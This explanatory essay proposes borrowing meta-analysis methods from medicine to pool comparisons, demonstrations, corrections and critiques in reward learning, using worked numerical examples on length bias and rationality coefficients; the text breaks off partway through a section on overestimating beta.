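# Pooling Different Kinds of Human Feedback with Methods from Medical Evidence Synthesis

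## The kinds of feedback, and how medicine pools unequal studies

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want a system to do from the feedback they give. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour or answer a number for how good it is, and developers then train the system to earn high numbers. Developers use feedback because such rules are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that success in many tasks is hard to define formally, and that a system that learns from a poor definition may exploit its loopholes. Feedback comes in several kinds, and each is prone to different errors. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine randomized trials with weaker studies of the same treatment, and they have developed tools for it since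 the late 1980s. Applying those tools to human feedback is a proposal and is not yet established practice.

Suppose a team is training an assistant to answer questions and has 10,000 quick comparisons, in which paid workers saw a long and a short answer to the same question and picked the better one. They picked the long one 60 per cent of the time. The team also has a few hundred answers that experts wrote themselves, most of them short, and about a hundred of the assistant's own answers that editors reworked, mostly by cutting. The team must decide whether the reward function should favour longer answers. The comparisons suggest that it should, and they far outnumber the other data, but the experts' answers and the editors' changes suggest that it should favour shorter ones.

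These figures are invented, but real collections show the same pattern. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) contains three versions of an answer to each of 2,187 prompts: one by a person, one by a language model, and the model's answer after an expert edited it. The human answers averaged 153 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model's 216 and the edited ones 184. The gap between person and model was wider on open questions, at 89 tokens against 186, and almost absent on rewriting tasks. The models were open ones from 2023 and 2024, and the project discarded answers that needed no editing or too much, so the averages may not hold for editors in general. Professional writers also don't always shorten model prose. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) sorts their edits into seven categories, one of which removes redundant exposition, while another adds specific detail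 and typically makes the text longer.

Annotators making quick comparisons tend to favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers studies that found this tendency in several separate collection efforts, and cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that training greatly amplifies even a slight bias of this kind. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but often no safer.

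It is harder to say whether the lean is a mistake. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare model-written answers to legal tasks, produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and chose the better version 67 per cent of the time. Since the better versions also tended to be longer, Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimated that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version went with length, assuming that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because a careful legal answer may need the extra words. The team with the assistant therefore cannot assume that the comparisons are wrong, and its experts may have written short answers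 because typing takes effort.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and critiques

A demonstration is a person's example of the wanted behaviour, such as a reply about deductible expenses that an accountant writes to show what she would like the assistant to say. A comparison is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better, like the paid workers' choices between long and short answers. A ranking orders three or more behaviours from best to worst, such as four draft replies. A correction is a person's change to a behaviour the system produced, as when an editor deletes the last two paragraphs of a reply. A critique is a judgement of what is good or bad in a behaviour, given in words or by marking parts of it. For example, a reader might highlight one sentence as false, or remark that the explanation is clear but repeats itself.

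A source is one body of feedback of one kind, collected in one way from one group of people or models. The team above has three sources. If it bought a second batch of comparisons from another supplier, it would have four sources but still three kinds of feedback.

A person can express the same wish in any of these forms. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot's owner, who may say that she disliked how it cleaned a table, tell it to use a different cleaner, or set a rule that wooden surfaces always need a special one. The forms differ in how much effort they take and how much information they convey. Comparisons are easy to give, and Kaufmann and colleagues list less bias and inconsistency among their advantages over absolute ratings, but each comparison carries little information. Demonstrations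 take more effort and have other weaknesses. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, a system that learns from them struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

That last weakness matters for pooling because the usual formal definitions leave it out. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define a comparison of two stretches of behaviour as a judgement of "better", "worse" or "equal". They define a correction to a stretch of behaviour ξ as a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ, and a demonstration as a sample from an expert. They generally assume that the expert acts optimally by the person's own internal reward. These definitions don't cover an editor who makes a draft worse or an expert who writes less than she thinks ideal.

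Developers already combine different kinds of feedback. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes three arrangements: starting with one kind, typically demonstrations, and refining with another; supplementing a main kind with a minor one, such as emergency stops; or merging several main kinds. None of these arrangements determines how much weight each source should get when the sources disagree. Before developers can weigh the sources, they need to put them all on one scale, which requires a model of how people choose, including a rationality coefficient (beta) for how reliably their choices follow the reward.

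### Noise and bias

Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical research, distinguishes random error from systematic error by imagining the same study repeated many times. Random error, or noise, scatters the results around the right answer and averages out as a source provides more data. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the results in a consistent direction, so they stay wrong on average however much data the source provides.

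Suppose that the assistant's users, reading both answers with care, would pick the longer one 45 per cent of the time, and that hurried workers pick it 60 per cent of the time. The bias is then 15 percentage points. The noise in a share *p* from *n* independent comparisons has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 4.9 points for 100 comparisons, 0.49 for 10,000 and 0.05 for a million. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the workers' 60 per cent narrows from roughly 50–70 to 59–61 and then to 59.9–60.1. None of the three intervals contains 45. The extra data only make the team surer of the wrong number.

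The two errors combine by a simple rule:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A million hurried comparisons therefore have a typical error of 15 points, all from bias. A dozen careful, unbiased comparisons would be a slightly better source by this measure, with a typical error of 14.4 points, all from noise.

Many studies use simulated feedback in place of people, and its errors tend to be only random. Metz and colleagues generated all their feedback from known reward functions and added random errors centred on zero. They acknowledge that real feedback may carry biases that depend on its kind, and they call for studies with human subjects to find realistic values. Good results in such a simulation show that a method can handle random error, which is the easier half of the team's problem, but not that it can handle bias.

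### Why medicine uses both trials and weaker studies

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance alone. Smokers and careful eaters therefore end up in both groups in similar proportions, and any chance differences tend to shrink as the trial gets larger. An observational study records what people chose or what their doctors prescribed, and those choices may be correlated with other things that affect health. Statisticians call the resulting error confounding. *A Fresh Look at Problem Areas in Research Methodology in Nutrition* gives the example of people who eat a lot of some dietary factor and have a 50 per cent higher risk of a disease, but who also smoke more. Because smoking is linked to the disease, it may account for all of the extra risk.

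Cohort studies and randomized trials give different results for beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other vegetables. The pooled cohort studies in *Dietary, circulating beta-carotene and risk of all-cause mortality* associate a higher intake with lower mortality. *Association Between Beta-Carotene Supplementation and Mortality* pools 31 randomized trials and finds no benefit. The risk of death with supplements was 1.02 times the risk without them (95 per cent interval 0.98 to 1.05). Confounding could explain the gap, since people who eat many vegetables may live healthily in other ways. The difference in what was studied could also explain it, because the cohorts measured diet and blood levels while the trials gave people supplements.

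Researchers still use observational data, partly because trials can be unethical, impractical or too expensive, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. Villner and Bottai (2025) observe in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* that trials also often enrol a restricted group of patients and give the treatment under conditions unlike ordinary use. Trials thus tend to have low internal bias (error from measuring badly what the study set out to measure) but high external bias (error from answering a question other than the one of interest), while observational studies tend to have the reverse.

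Observational studies can agree with trials on average and still have a large bias on a particular question. Wang and colleagues compared each of 106 observational analyses with the trial it was designed to imitate. In 79 per cent of the pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance would allow, and the average ratio between them was 0.97. The correlation was a moderate 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs with the closest imitation. The direction of the error also varied by outcome. The ratio was 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes, though these figures come from only nine and five pairs. Similarly, *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* reports an average ratio of 1.00, but the range to expect for a single new pair is 0.64 to 1.56.

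Reviewers often pool the designs anyway. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* draws on 346 clinical questions for which published meta-analyses had combined both designs in one average. In *Classifying information-sharing methods*, Nikolaidis, Woods and colleagues (2021) use "lumping" to mean treating indirect evidence as fully interchangeable with direct evidence, and "splitting" to mean leaving it out. Methods such as power priors fall between the two, including an outside data set but giving it less weight.

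### Fixed-effect and random-effects pooling

Most meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from two or more studies, is some version of a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, put it. If study *i* yields the estimate $y_i$ and receives the weight $w_i$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

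Fixed-effect pooling weights each estimate by one over its variance, $w_i = 1/v_i$, where $v_i$ is the squared standard error. This inverse-variance weighting makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925 and explain that it requires every study to estimate the same effect with zero bias.

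Random-effects pooling lets each study have a true effect of its own, scattered around a common mean with variance τ². The weights become

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

The between-study variance τ² measures heterogeneity, that is, differences between studies beyond what their noise explains. The best-known way to estimate it, from DerSimonian and Laird in 1986, starts from the fixed-effect weights and the fixed-effect result for *k* studies:

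$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \hat\theta)^2}{v_i}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right)$$

For the assistant, the unknown quantity is the reward of a long answer minus the reward of a short one, on a log-odds scale. Zero means that length makes no difference, and the workers' 60 to 40 split comes to about +0.40. We assume that the team has somehow placed its demonstrations and corrections on the same scale, and we have invented the estimates for those two sources.

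| Source | Estimate | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +0.40 | 0.02 | 97.3% | 36.5% |
| Demonstrations | −0.30 | 0.15 | 1.7% | 32.9% |
| Corrections | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 30.6% |

Fixed-effect pooling gives +0.38, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 0.42, and the feedback from experts and editors barely affects this estimate. For random effects, *Q* is 29.95 and τ² is 0.206, which is so much larger than the differences in noise that the weights become nearly equal. The pooled estimate drops to −0.01, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.52. Cochrane (2022) notes in its training slides that random-effects pooling gives small studies relatively more weight.

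The second answer also rests on an assumption about bias, though it looks more sensible because it reflects the disagreement. Zou and Ding explain that each study's estimate must still be right on average after allowing for the scatter between studies. Villner and Bottai describe the underlying condition, exchangeability, which requires that nothing known about a study predict whether its true effect is above or below the mean. That condition doesn't hold here, because anyone familiar with the research on length would expect any error in the hurried comparisons to be upwards.

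If the team buys another 10,000 comparisons from a second supplier and gets the same result of +0.40 with the same standard error, two precise sources now agree. The estimate of τ² therefore falls from 0.206 to 0.011, and the random-effects result rises from −0.01 to +0.26, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.39. If careful readers would choose the longer answer 45 per cent of the time, the right value is −0.20, which is outside that interval. The team has learned only that a second group of hurried people behaves like the first, and nothing new about length. With so few sources, the estimate of τ² is unreliable in any case. Medicine often has the same problem. Villner and Bottai cite a finding that three quarters of the random-effects analyses in Cochrane's database included fewer than five studies.

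*Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysts' choices of method can make observational results look more precise than they are, and that inverse-variance weighting then gives those studies too much weight. The same problem can arise with human feedback. If twenty workers made all 10,000 comparisons, and each consistently prefers longer or shorter answers, a standard error that treats the comparisons as independent will be much too small.

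### From studies to sources

The example has already borrowed the medical vocabulary. Set out in full, the correspondence is this:

| Medicine | Reward learning | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Source | The 10,000 quick comparisons |
| Treatment effect | Reward difference between two behaviours | Reward of a long answer minus that of a short one |
| Study design | Kind of feedback | Comparison, demonstration or correction |
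| Target population | Intended user | The people who will put questions to the assistant |

This analogy still has to be tested, and it has two main weaknesses. Random assignment gives trials a special standing among study designs, and no kind of human feedback has an equivalent reason to be trusted over the others. Experimenters can randomly assign the length of an answer, which separates length from quality in the answers people judge, but this doesn't remove a worker's preference for long answers. Human feedback also has no outcome that can be counted the way deaths can. A reward difference is an inference about what people want, and the way a team asks may shape what they appear to want.

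The test is to collect careful judgements from the intended users, keep them out of the pooling, and see whether an estimate that allows for bias predicts them better than one that simply counts every label.

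## Putting every kind of feedback on one reward scale

A pooled average makes sense only if the estimates measure the same quantity. Developers cannot average a 60 per cent share of choices with the word counts of experts' answers, just as doctors cannot average deaths in one trial with blood pressure in another. The earlier calculation for the assistant assumed a common log-odds scale. To justify that assumption, the team needs a model of how each kind of feedback depends on the reward.

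Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed such a model, and later work on mixed feedback builds on it. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice in which the person tends to pick options with a higher reward. The choice set *C* contains everything the person could have done. For a paid worker it is the two answers on the screen, and for an accountant writing a demonstration it is every reply she could have typed. The grounding function ψ turns each option into a behaviour, because a reward function gives numbers to behaviours and has none for clicks or remarks. If someone tells a robot to avoid the rug, for example, the grounding function turns those words into the set of paths that stay off the rug. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then

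$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where *r* is the reward function and β is the rationality coefficient. When an option corresponds to several behaviours, their average reward goes into the formula.

Suppose three draft replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0, a person picks each a third of the time. With β = 1, she picks the best one 67 per cent of the time, and with β = 3, 95 per cent. As β grows without limit, she always picks the best, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set.

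Psychologists and economists have long used this rule. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the idea that people settle for something close enough to the best. The rule follows if the modeller assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

### The likelihood of each kind of feedback

The likelihood of a piece of feedback is its probability under a given reward function. A learner searches for reward functions that make the feedback it received probable, so each kind of feedback needs a formula for its likelihood.

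For a comparison between behaviours *A* and *B*, the choice set has two members and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))}$$

The log-odds of choosing *A* equal β(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)). If β is 1, the workers' 60 to 40 split gives a reward difference of +0.40, as before.

Jeon and colleagues do not list rankings among their examples, but the same rule covers them if the person first picks the best behaviour, then the best of those left, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For behaviours ranked from $b_1$ down to $b_K$,

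$$P(b_1 \succ \dots \succ b_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(b_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(\beta\, r(b_j))}$$

With β = 1, the three draft replies end up in the right order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 per cent. A ranking of four replies contains three choices, so a team that splits it into six pairs and counts them as independent comparisons will make the source look more precise than it is.

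The formula for a demonstration *d* has the same shape, but its choice set Ξ contains every behaviour that the person could have shown:

$$P(d \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(d))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

The sum in the denominator makes the formula hard to use. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the set being summed over may be infinite, which generally rules out using the formula directly, and treats demonstrations as orderings instead. Other researchers approximate the sum by sampling. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, follow a third approach, which breaks the demonstration into steps. At each step, the person chooses among the available actions according to the total reward she can still expect after taking each one.

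If the team cares only about length, it can reduce the set to two options, long and short. Suppose 85 of 200 expert answers are long. The log-odds of a long answer are then −0.30, with a standard error of 0.14, calculated as $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ for a share *p* of *n* choices. These are close to the invented figures in the earlier table.

For a correction, the options are the changes the person could have made. If she makes the change Δ to a behaviour *b*, then

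$$P(\Delta \mid r, b) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(b+\Delta))}{\sum_{\Delta'} \exp(\beta\, r(b+\Delta'))}$$

In robotics the grounding takes some work, because a person pushes the arm at one moment and the learner has to find a smooth path that passes through the new point and otherwise stays near the old path. With text, the grounding is the edited answer. A more cautious version of the formula has only two options, the original and the edited behaviour, so the correction becomes a comparison. If a tired editor fixes one comma and stops, the full formula counts this as evidence that no other change would have been better, whereas the two-option version implies only that the fix helped. Under the two-option version, 45 answers that grew longer and 55 that grew shorter give an estimate of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, again as in the table.

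Critiques need the most assumptions. When a reader marks the best passage of an answer, the choice set is every passage of the same length, and the usual formula applies. When she writes a remark λ, the formula becomes

$$P(\lambda \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(\lambda)\big)}{\sum_{\lambda' \in \Lambda} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(\lambda')\big)}$$

where $\bar r(\lambda)$ is the average reward of the behaviours that fit the remark. To use it, the team must decide which remarks she might have made instead (the set Λ), which answers fit each remark, and how likely each fitting answer is. Jeon and colleagues count all fitting behaviours as equally likely. The team must also assume that she made the remark to steer the assistant towards better answers, and not to be polite, say.

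The interpretation of a remark depends on which alternative remarks the learner considers. Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by standing still. A person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, but the robot can only infer that they wanted something else if "stand still" is on its list of alternatives. Approval and disapproval also depend on a comparison, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. For example, a reader who is used to excellent answers may mark down a good one.

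### Adding up the sources

If the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

$$\log L(r) = \sum_{s} \sum_{i} \log P(c_{si} \mid r, C_{si}, \beta_s)$$

Here *s* indexes the sources, *i* indexes the pieces of feedback in each, and every source has its own β. Baur and colleagues built a learner that uses an approximation of this sum for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. They point out that it needs no hand-set weights for each kind, since the data and the likelihoods determine how much each one counts. The developers must still set or infer the rationality coefficients, which act much like weights.

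For the assistant, with β = 1 throughout, the sum covers 10,300 choices, of which 6,130 favour a long answer. The best-fitting reward difference is +0.39, almost exactly the +0.38 from fixed-effect pooling, because both methods treat all disagreement between sources as noise. A large biased source therefore dominates the joint likelihood as easily as it does the fixed-effect estimate.

### Why beta and the size of the reward cannot be separated

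In all of these formulas, β and the reward appear only as a product. A reward difference of 0.4 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 0.2 with β = 2, so we cannot distinguish the two with any amount of data from that source. Adding a constant to every reward also does not change the predictions.

This is mostly harmless within one source, because both versions of the reward function rank the behaviours in the same order. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) therefore ignore the coefficient when they learn from comparisons alone. They warn that it starts to matter when the learner must also satisfy a second objective, because rescaling the reward then affects that objective too. Adding a second source of feedback makes the coefficient matter in the same way.

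In an invented example, experts and paid workers compare replies that begin by repeating the question with replies that don't. The true reward difference is −0.5 for both groups, but the experts choose more reliably. The learner assumes β = 1 for everyone.

| | Experts | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 400 | 10,000 |
| True β | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share choosing the reply that repeats the question | 27% | 44% |
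| Estimate with β assumed to be 1 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Standard error | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Estimate with the true β | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The estimates from experts and workers conflict only when the groups aren't each given the right coefficient. In that case, the estimates are −1.00 and −0.25, more than six standard errors apart, and fixed-effect pooling gives −0.27, about half the right value.

A wrong but positive coefficient can change an estimate's size but not its sign. No choice of positive coefficients can therefore reconcile the estimates for length, which are +0.40 from the comparisons and −0.30 from the demonstrations. If noise is too small to explain the gap, at least one source must be biased, or the two must be measuring different things.

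Baur and colleagues tested what happens when a learner overrates one source. In two small simulated grids, they generated one demonstration with β = 0.1, which makes the moves nearly random, while the learner assumed β = 10. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal, performance fell from 100 to 38 in one grid and to 50 in the other, even though the learner also had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 observations of whether and when a supervisor stopped the system. When the learner overrated the comparisons instead, performance stayed at about 90. A demonstration contains a choice at every step, so overrating even one can lower performance a lot. All of this feedback was simulated, and its errors were random.

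Each source of feedback also needs its own coefficient, since one value per kind of feedback may be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two sets of demonstrations, one given without guidance and one given after the robot had drawn people's attention to features they had neglected. The learner fits one reward function to both sets but gives each its own rationality coefficients.

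The size of β depends partly on the person and partly on the units of the quantity it multiplies. In the simulations by Baur and colleagues, the β for comparisons multiplies the average reward per step, while the β for demonstrations multiplies the total reward still to come. A β of 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations therefore does not mean that the demonstrators were twice as reliable.

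A team can fix the scale by setting β to 1 for one source and expressing the others relative to it. To compare two sources, it needs several reward differences that both have judged, because with only one, any disagreement in size could be due to β. If the experts' log-odds are four times the workers' on accuracy, tone and repetition, a fourfold difference in β is a good explanation, and any feature that breaks the pattern should be examined further. The next section covers how to estimate the coefficients from data.

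### What each kind of feedback can reveal

Even with the right coefficients and unlimited data, a source of feedback may not determine the whole reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which reward functions would produce exactly the same data. If two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. For example, an accountant who always writes her best answer shows that a short, correct reply is best, but not whether she would prefer a long, correct reply to a short, wrong one. This gap is harmless if the assistant can always give the best reply, but it matters when the assistant has to choose between two flawed ones.

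Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare the kinds of feedback by how far they narrow the set of possible reward functions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w^\top \Phi$, and that people never make mistakes (β is infinite). Each judgement that one behaviour is better than another then cuts away part of the space of weights:

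$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})\big) \ge 0$$

They prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. A demonstration is equivalent to a set of comparisons between the best behaviour and the alternatives from the same starting point. A correction compares two behaviours from the same starting point. So if people can compare any two behaviours, their comparisons can reveal everything that demonstrations and corrections can. They also assume that at least one comparison adds an ordering that the other kind of feedback does not already imply, and the result that comparisons reveal strictly more follows almost directly from this assumption.

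The assistant's workers compare two answers to the same question, not any two behaviours. An editor's correction also involves two such answers, so the argument for preferring comparisons to corrections doesn't apply here. However, comparisons can still rank two imperfect answers, which perfect demonstrations cannot.

The ranking also changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of each kind in a small grid, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons caught up after 15 to 20 pieces. They also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that only feedback from another environment resolves. By the same reasoning, a team that collects feedback only on tax questions may learn nothing about how the assistant should talk to someone who is upset.

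A less obvious problem with assuming that people make no mistakes is that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of their preferences. Noisy comparisons also reveal how strong a preference is, because people get close calls wrong more often. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning some amount or losing 10. People who compare the outcomes without error rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is a good idea only if the win is worth more than 10. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that comparisons with the standard kind of noise and a known β determine the total reward of every behaviour up to a constant, provided that people can see everything relevant.

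### Misjudging the choice set

The learner sees what the person chose, but for demonstrations, corrections and critiques it has to guess what else she could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

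The same mistake could explain the experts' short answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 200 experts worked under a word limit that ruled out long answers. Their short answers are not evidence about which length they prefer. The other 140 experts wrote 85 long answers and 55 short ones, which gives an estimate of +0.44 instead of −0.30. A wrong choice set can therefore reverse the sign of an estimate, which a wrong β cannot do. Collecting more demonstrations under the same word limit would not remove this bias.

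Freedman and colleagues measured the loss when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They used simulated grids where the robot had to reach a goal worth 2 points and might cross lava on the way. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path available to her, but the robot assumed she was choosing from a different set of paths. Typically, the robot still behaved as well as it would have with the right set. The mean loss was 0.23 points when the robot's set contained all of her options plus a better one that she did not have. It rose to 2.06 points, with a worst case of 24.7, when the robot's set also lacked some of her real options. Her choice can then be the worst path in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. In one example, it inferred that she liked both long paths and lava.

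They suggest that developers assume a large choice set when unsure, which makes these reversals less likely. This is sensible, but it wouldn't protect the team from the word limit, because the choice set the learner assumes is already too large in that case. Asking the experts what constraints they worked under would help more.

Interface design can also change the set. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from corrections assume that the person moves the robot, and adds the option of moving nearby objects. Someone who shifts a vase out of the robot's way without touching its arm has still given a correction, and a learner that models only pushes on the arm will miss it.

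### Comparisons that follow regret

The formula for comparisons assumes that people add up the reward in each behaviour they see and tend to pick the larger sum. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge unfinished behaviour this way. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward so far because nothing bad has happened, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

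They propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best the system could have done. When the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a stretch σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\textstyle\sum_\sigma r + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that the system can still collect from a given point. The log-odds of preferring one stretch to another are then the difference in their regrets.

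Two unfinished conversations might start with the same vague request. In one, the assistant guesses what the user means, earning a reward of 1 with nothing more to gain. In the other, it asks a clarifying question, earning 0 so far but with 3 still to come. People who judge by regret prefer the question 88 per cent of the time (log-odds of +2). A learner that assumes they are adding up the reward earned so far will infer that the question itself is worth 2 more than the guess, when it is worth 1 less. It may then train an assistant that keeps asking questions. If this feedback is pooled with experts' demonstrations of complete conversations, the two sources will seem to disagree about clarifying questions even though the people agree.

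To test the idea, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare short clips of a delivery van on a grid. They first taught the workers the task and its rewards, expressed in dollars, and dropped those who had not understood it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people made. Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was a lot of data, but regret succeeded more often when there was little. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons to improve the summed-reward model's results.

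Assuming regret is risky too, because it requires people to recognize the best course of action, which is doubtful when they are not experts. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that if people add up reward but the learner assumes regret, the learner can again end up with the wrong preferences. It recommends a model that adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the reward so far, and this model still works if people only add up what they see. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a compromise, which requires people to understand only how the system they are watching will continue. It reports that most work still assumes summed reward.

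The choice makes no difference for the assistant's comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models agree when both behaviours start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions, but critiques that mark one passage of an answer don't meet them. A reader may praise an opening paragraph for what it adds by itself or for how it sets up a later explanation, and the mark looks the same either way.

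## Measuring how noisy each kind of feedback is

A team that sets β to 1 for every source treats a hurried click as being as reliable as a carefully written answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that much earlier work did this or picked another fixed value by rule of thumb. They propose measuring β separately for each kind of feedback.

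### Fitting beta on tasks with a known reward

Since ordinary feedback cannot separate β from the size of the reward, Ghosal and colleagues fix the reward. They tell people which reward function $r'$ to follow, collect their choices $c_i$ from the options $C_i$, and find the β that makes those choices most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \Big[\beta\, r'(\psi(c_i)) - \log \sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta\, r'(\psi(c))\big)\Big]$$

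If one option in every comparison is worth *d* more than the other, the estimated coefficient is the log-odds of picking the better option, divided by *d*. Suppose the assistant's team writes a scoring guide and prepares 100 pairs of replies that differ by exactly one point. Experts pick the better reply 88 times and paid workers 62 times. Their coefficients are 2.0 and 0.5, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2. The same coefficients reconciled the two groups in the earlier example about repeating the question.

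Ghosal and colleagues concede that the method assumes researchers can get someone to adopt a given reward function. An annotator may be more or less reliable when applying a scoring guide than when expressing her own preferences, so a team should at least keep the interface and time limits of the real task. Ghosal and colleagues add that a team could instead fit β to feedback whose reward function is unknown, by averaging over the possible reward functions, but would then have to set the scale of the rewards some other way.

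Ghosal and colleagues' main experiments use simulated people on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell has one of four colours, and the reward function gives each colour a number of points. The learner considers 1,000 candidate reward functions, all scaled to the same size so that it cannot make up for a wrong β by stretching the rewards. It fits β on four randomly chosen calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then infers a new reward from five more. The researchers score the result by regret, where 0 means behaving as well as possible under the true reward and 1 means doing no better than random movement.

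The tests covered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The fitted β coefficients had mean errors of 0.05 to 0.06. Learners that used these fitted values did about as well as learners given the true β. When the simulated people were very noisy, they also did much better than learners that assumed β = 1.

In a user study on the same kind of grid, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which the screen showed as points per colour. Demonstrations were deliberately hard because the grid advanced six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of a person's reward functions and inferred the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

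For demonstrations, fitting β worked better than using the default of 1 (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials come from only seven people, but the error bars treat them as separate observations, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values indicate.

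### Why overestimating beta does more harm

In the simulations, assuming β = 1 did a lot of damage when the true value was much lower, and little when it was higher. Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with three propositions.

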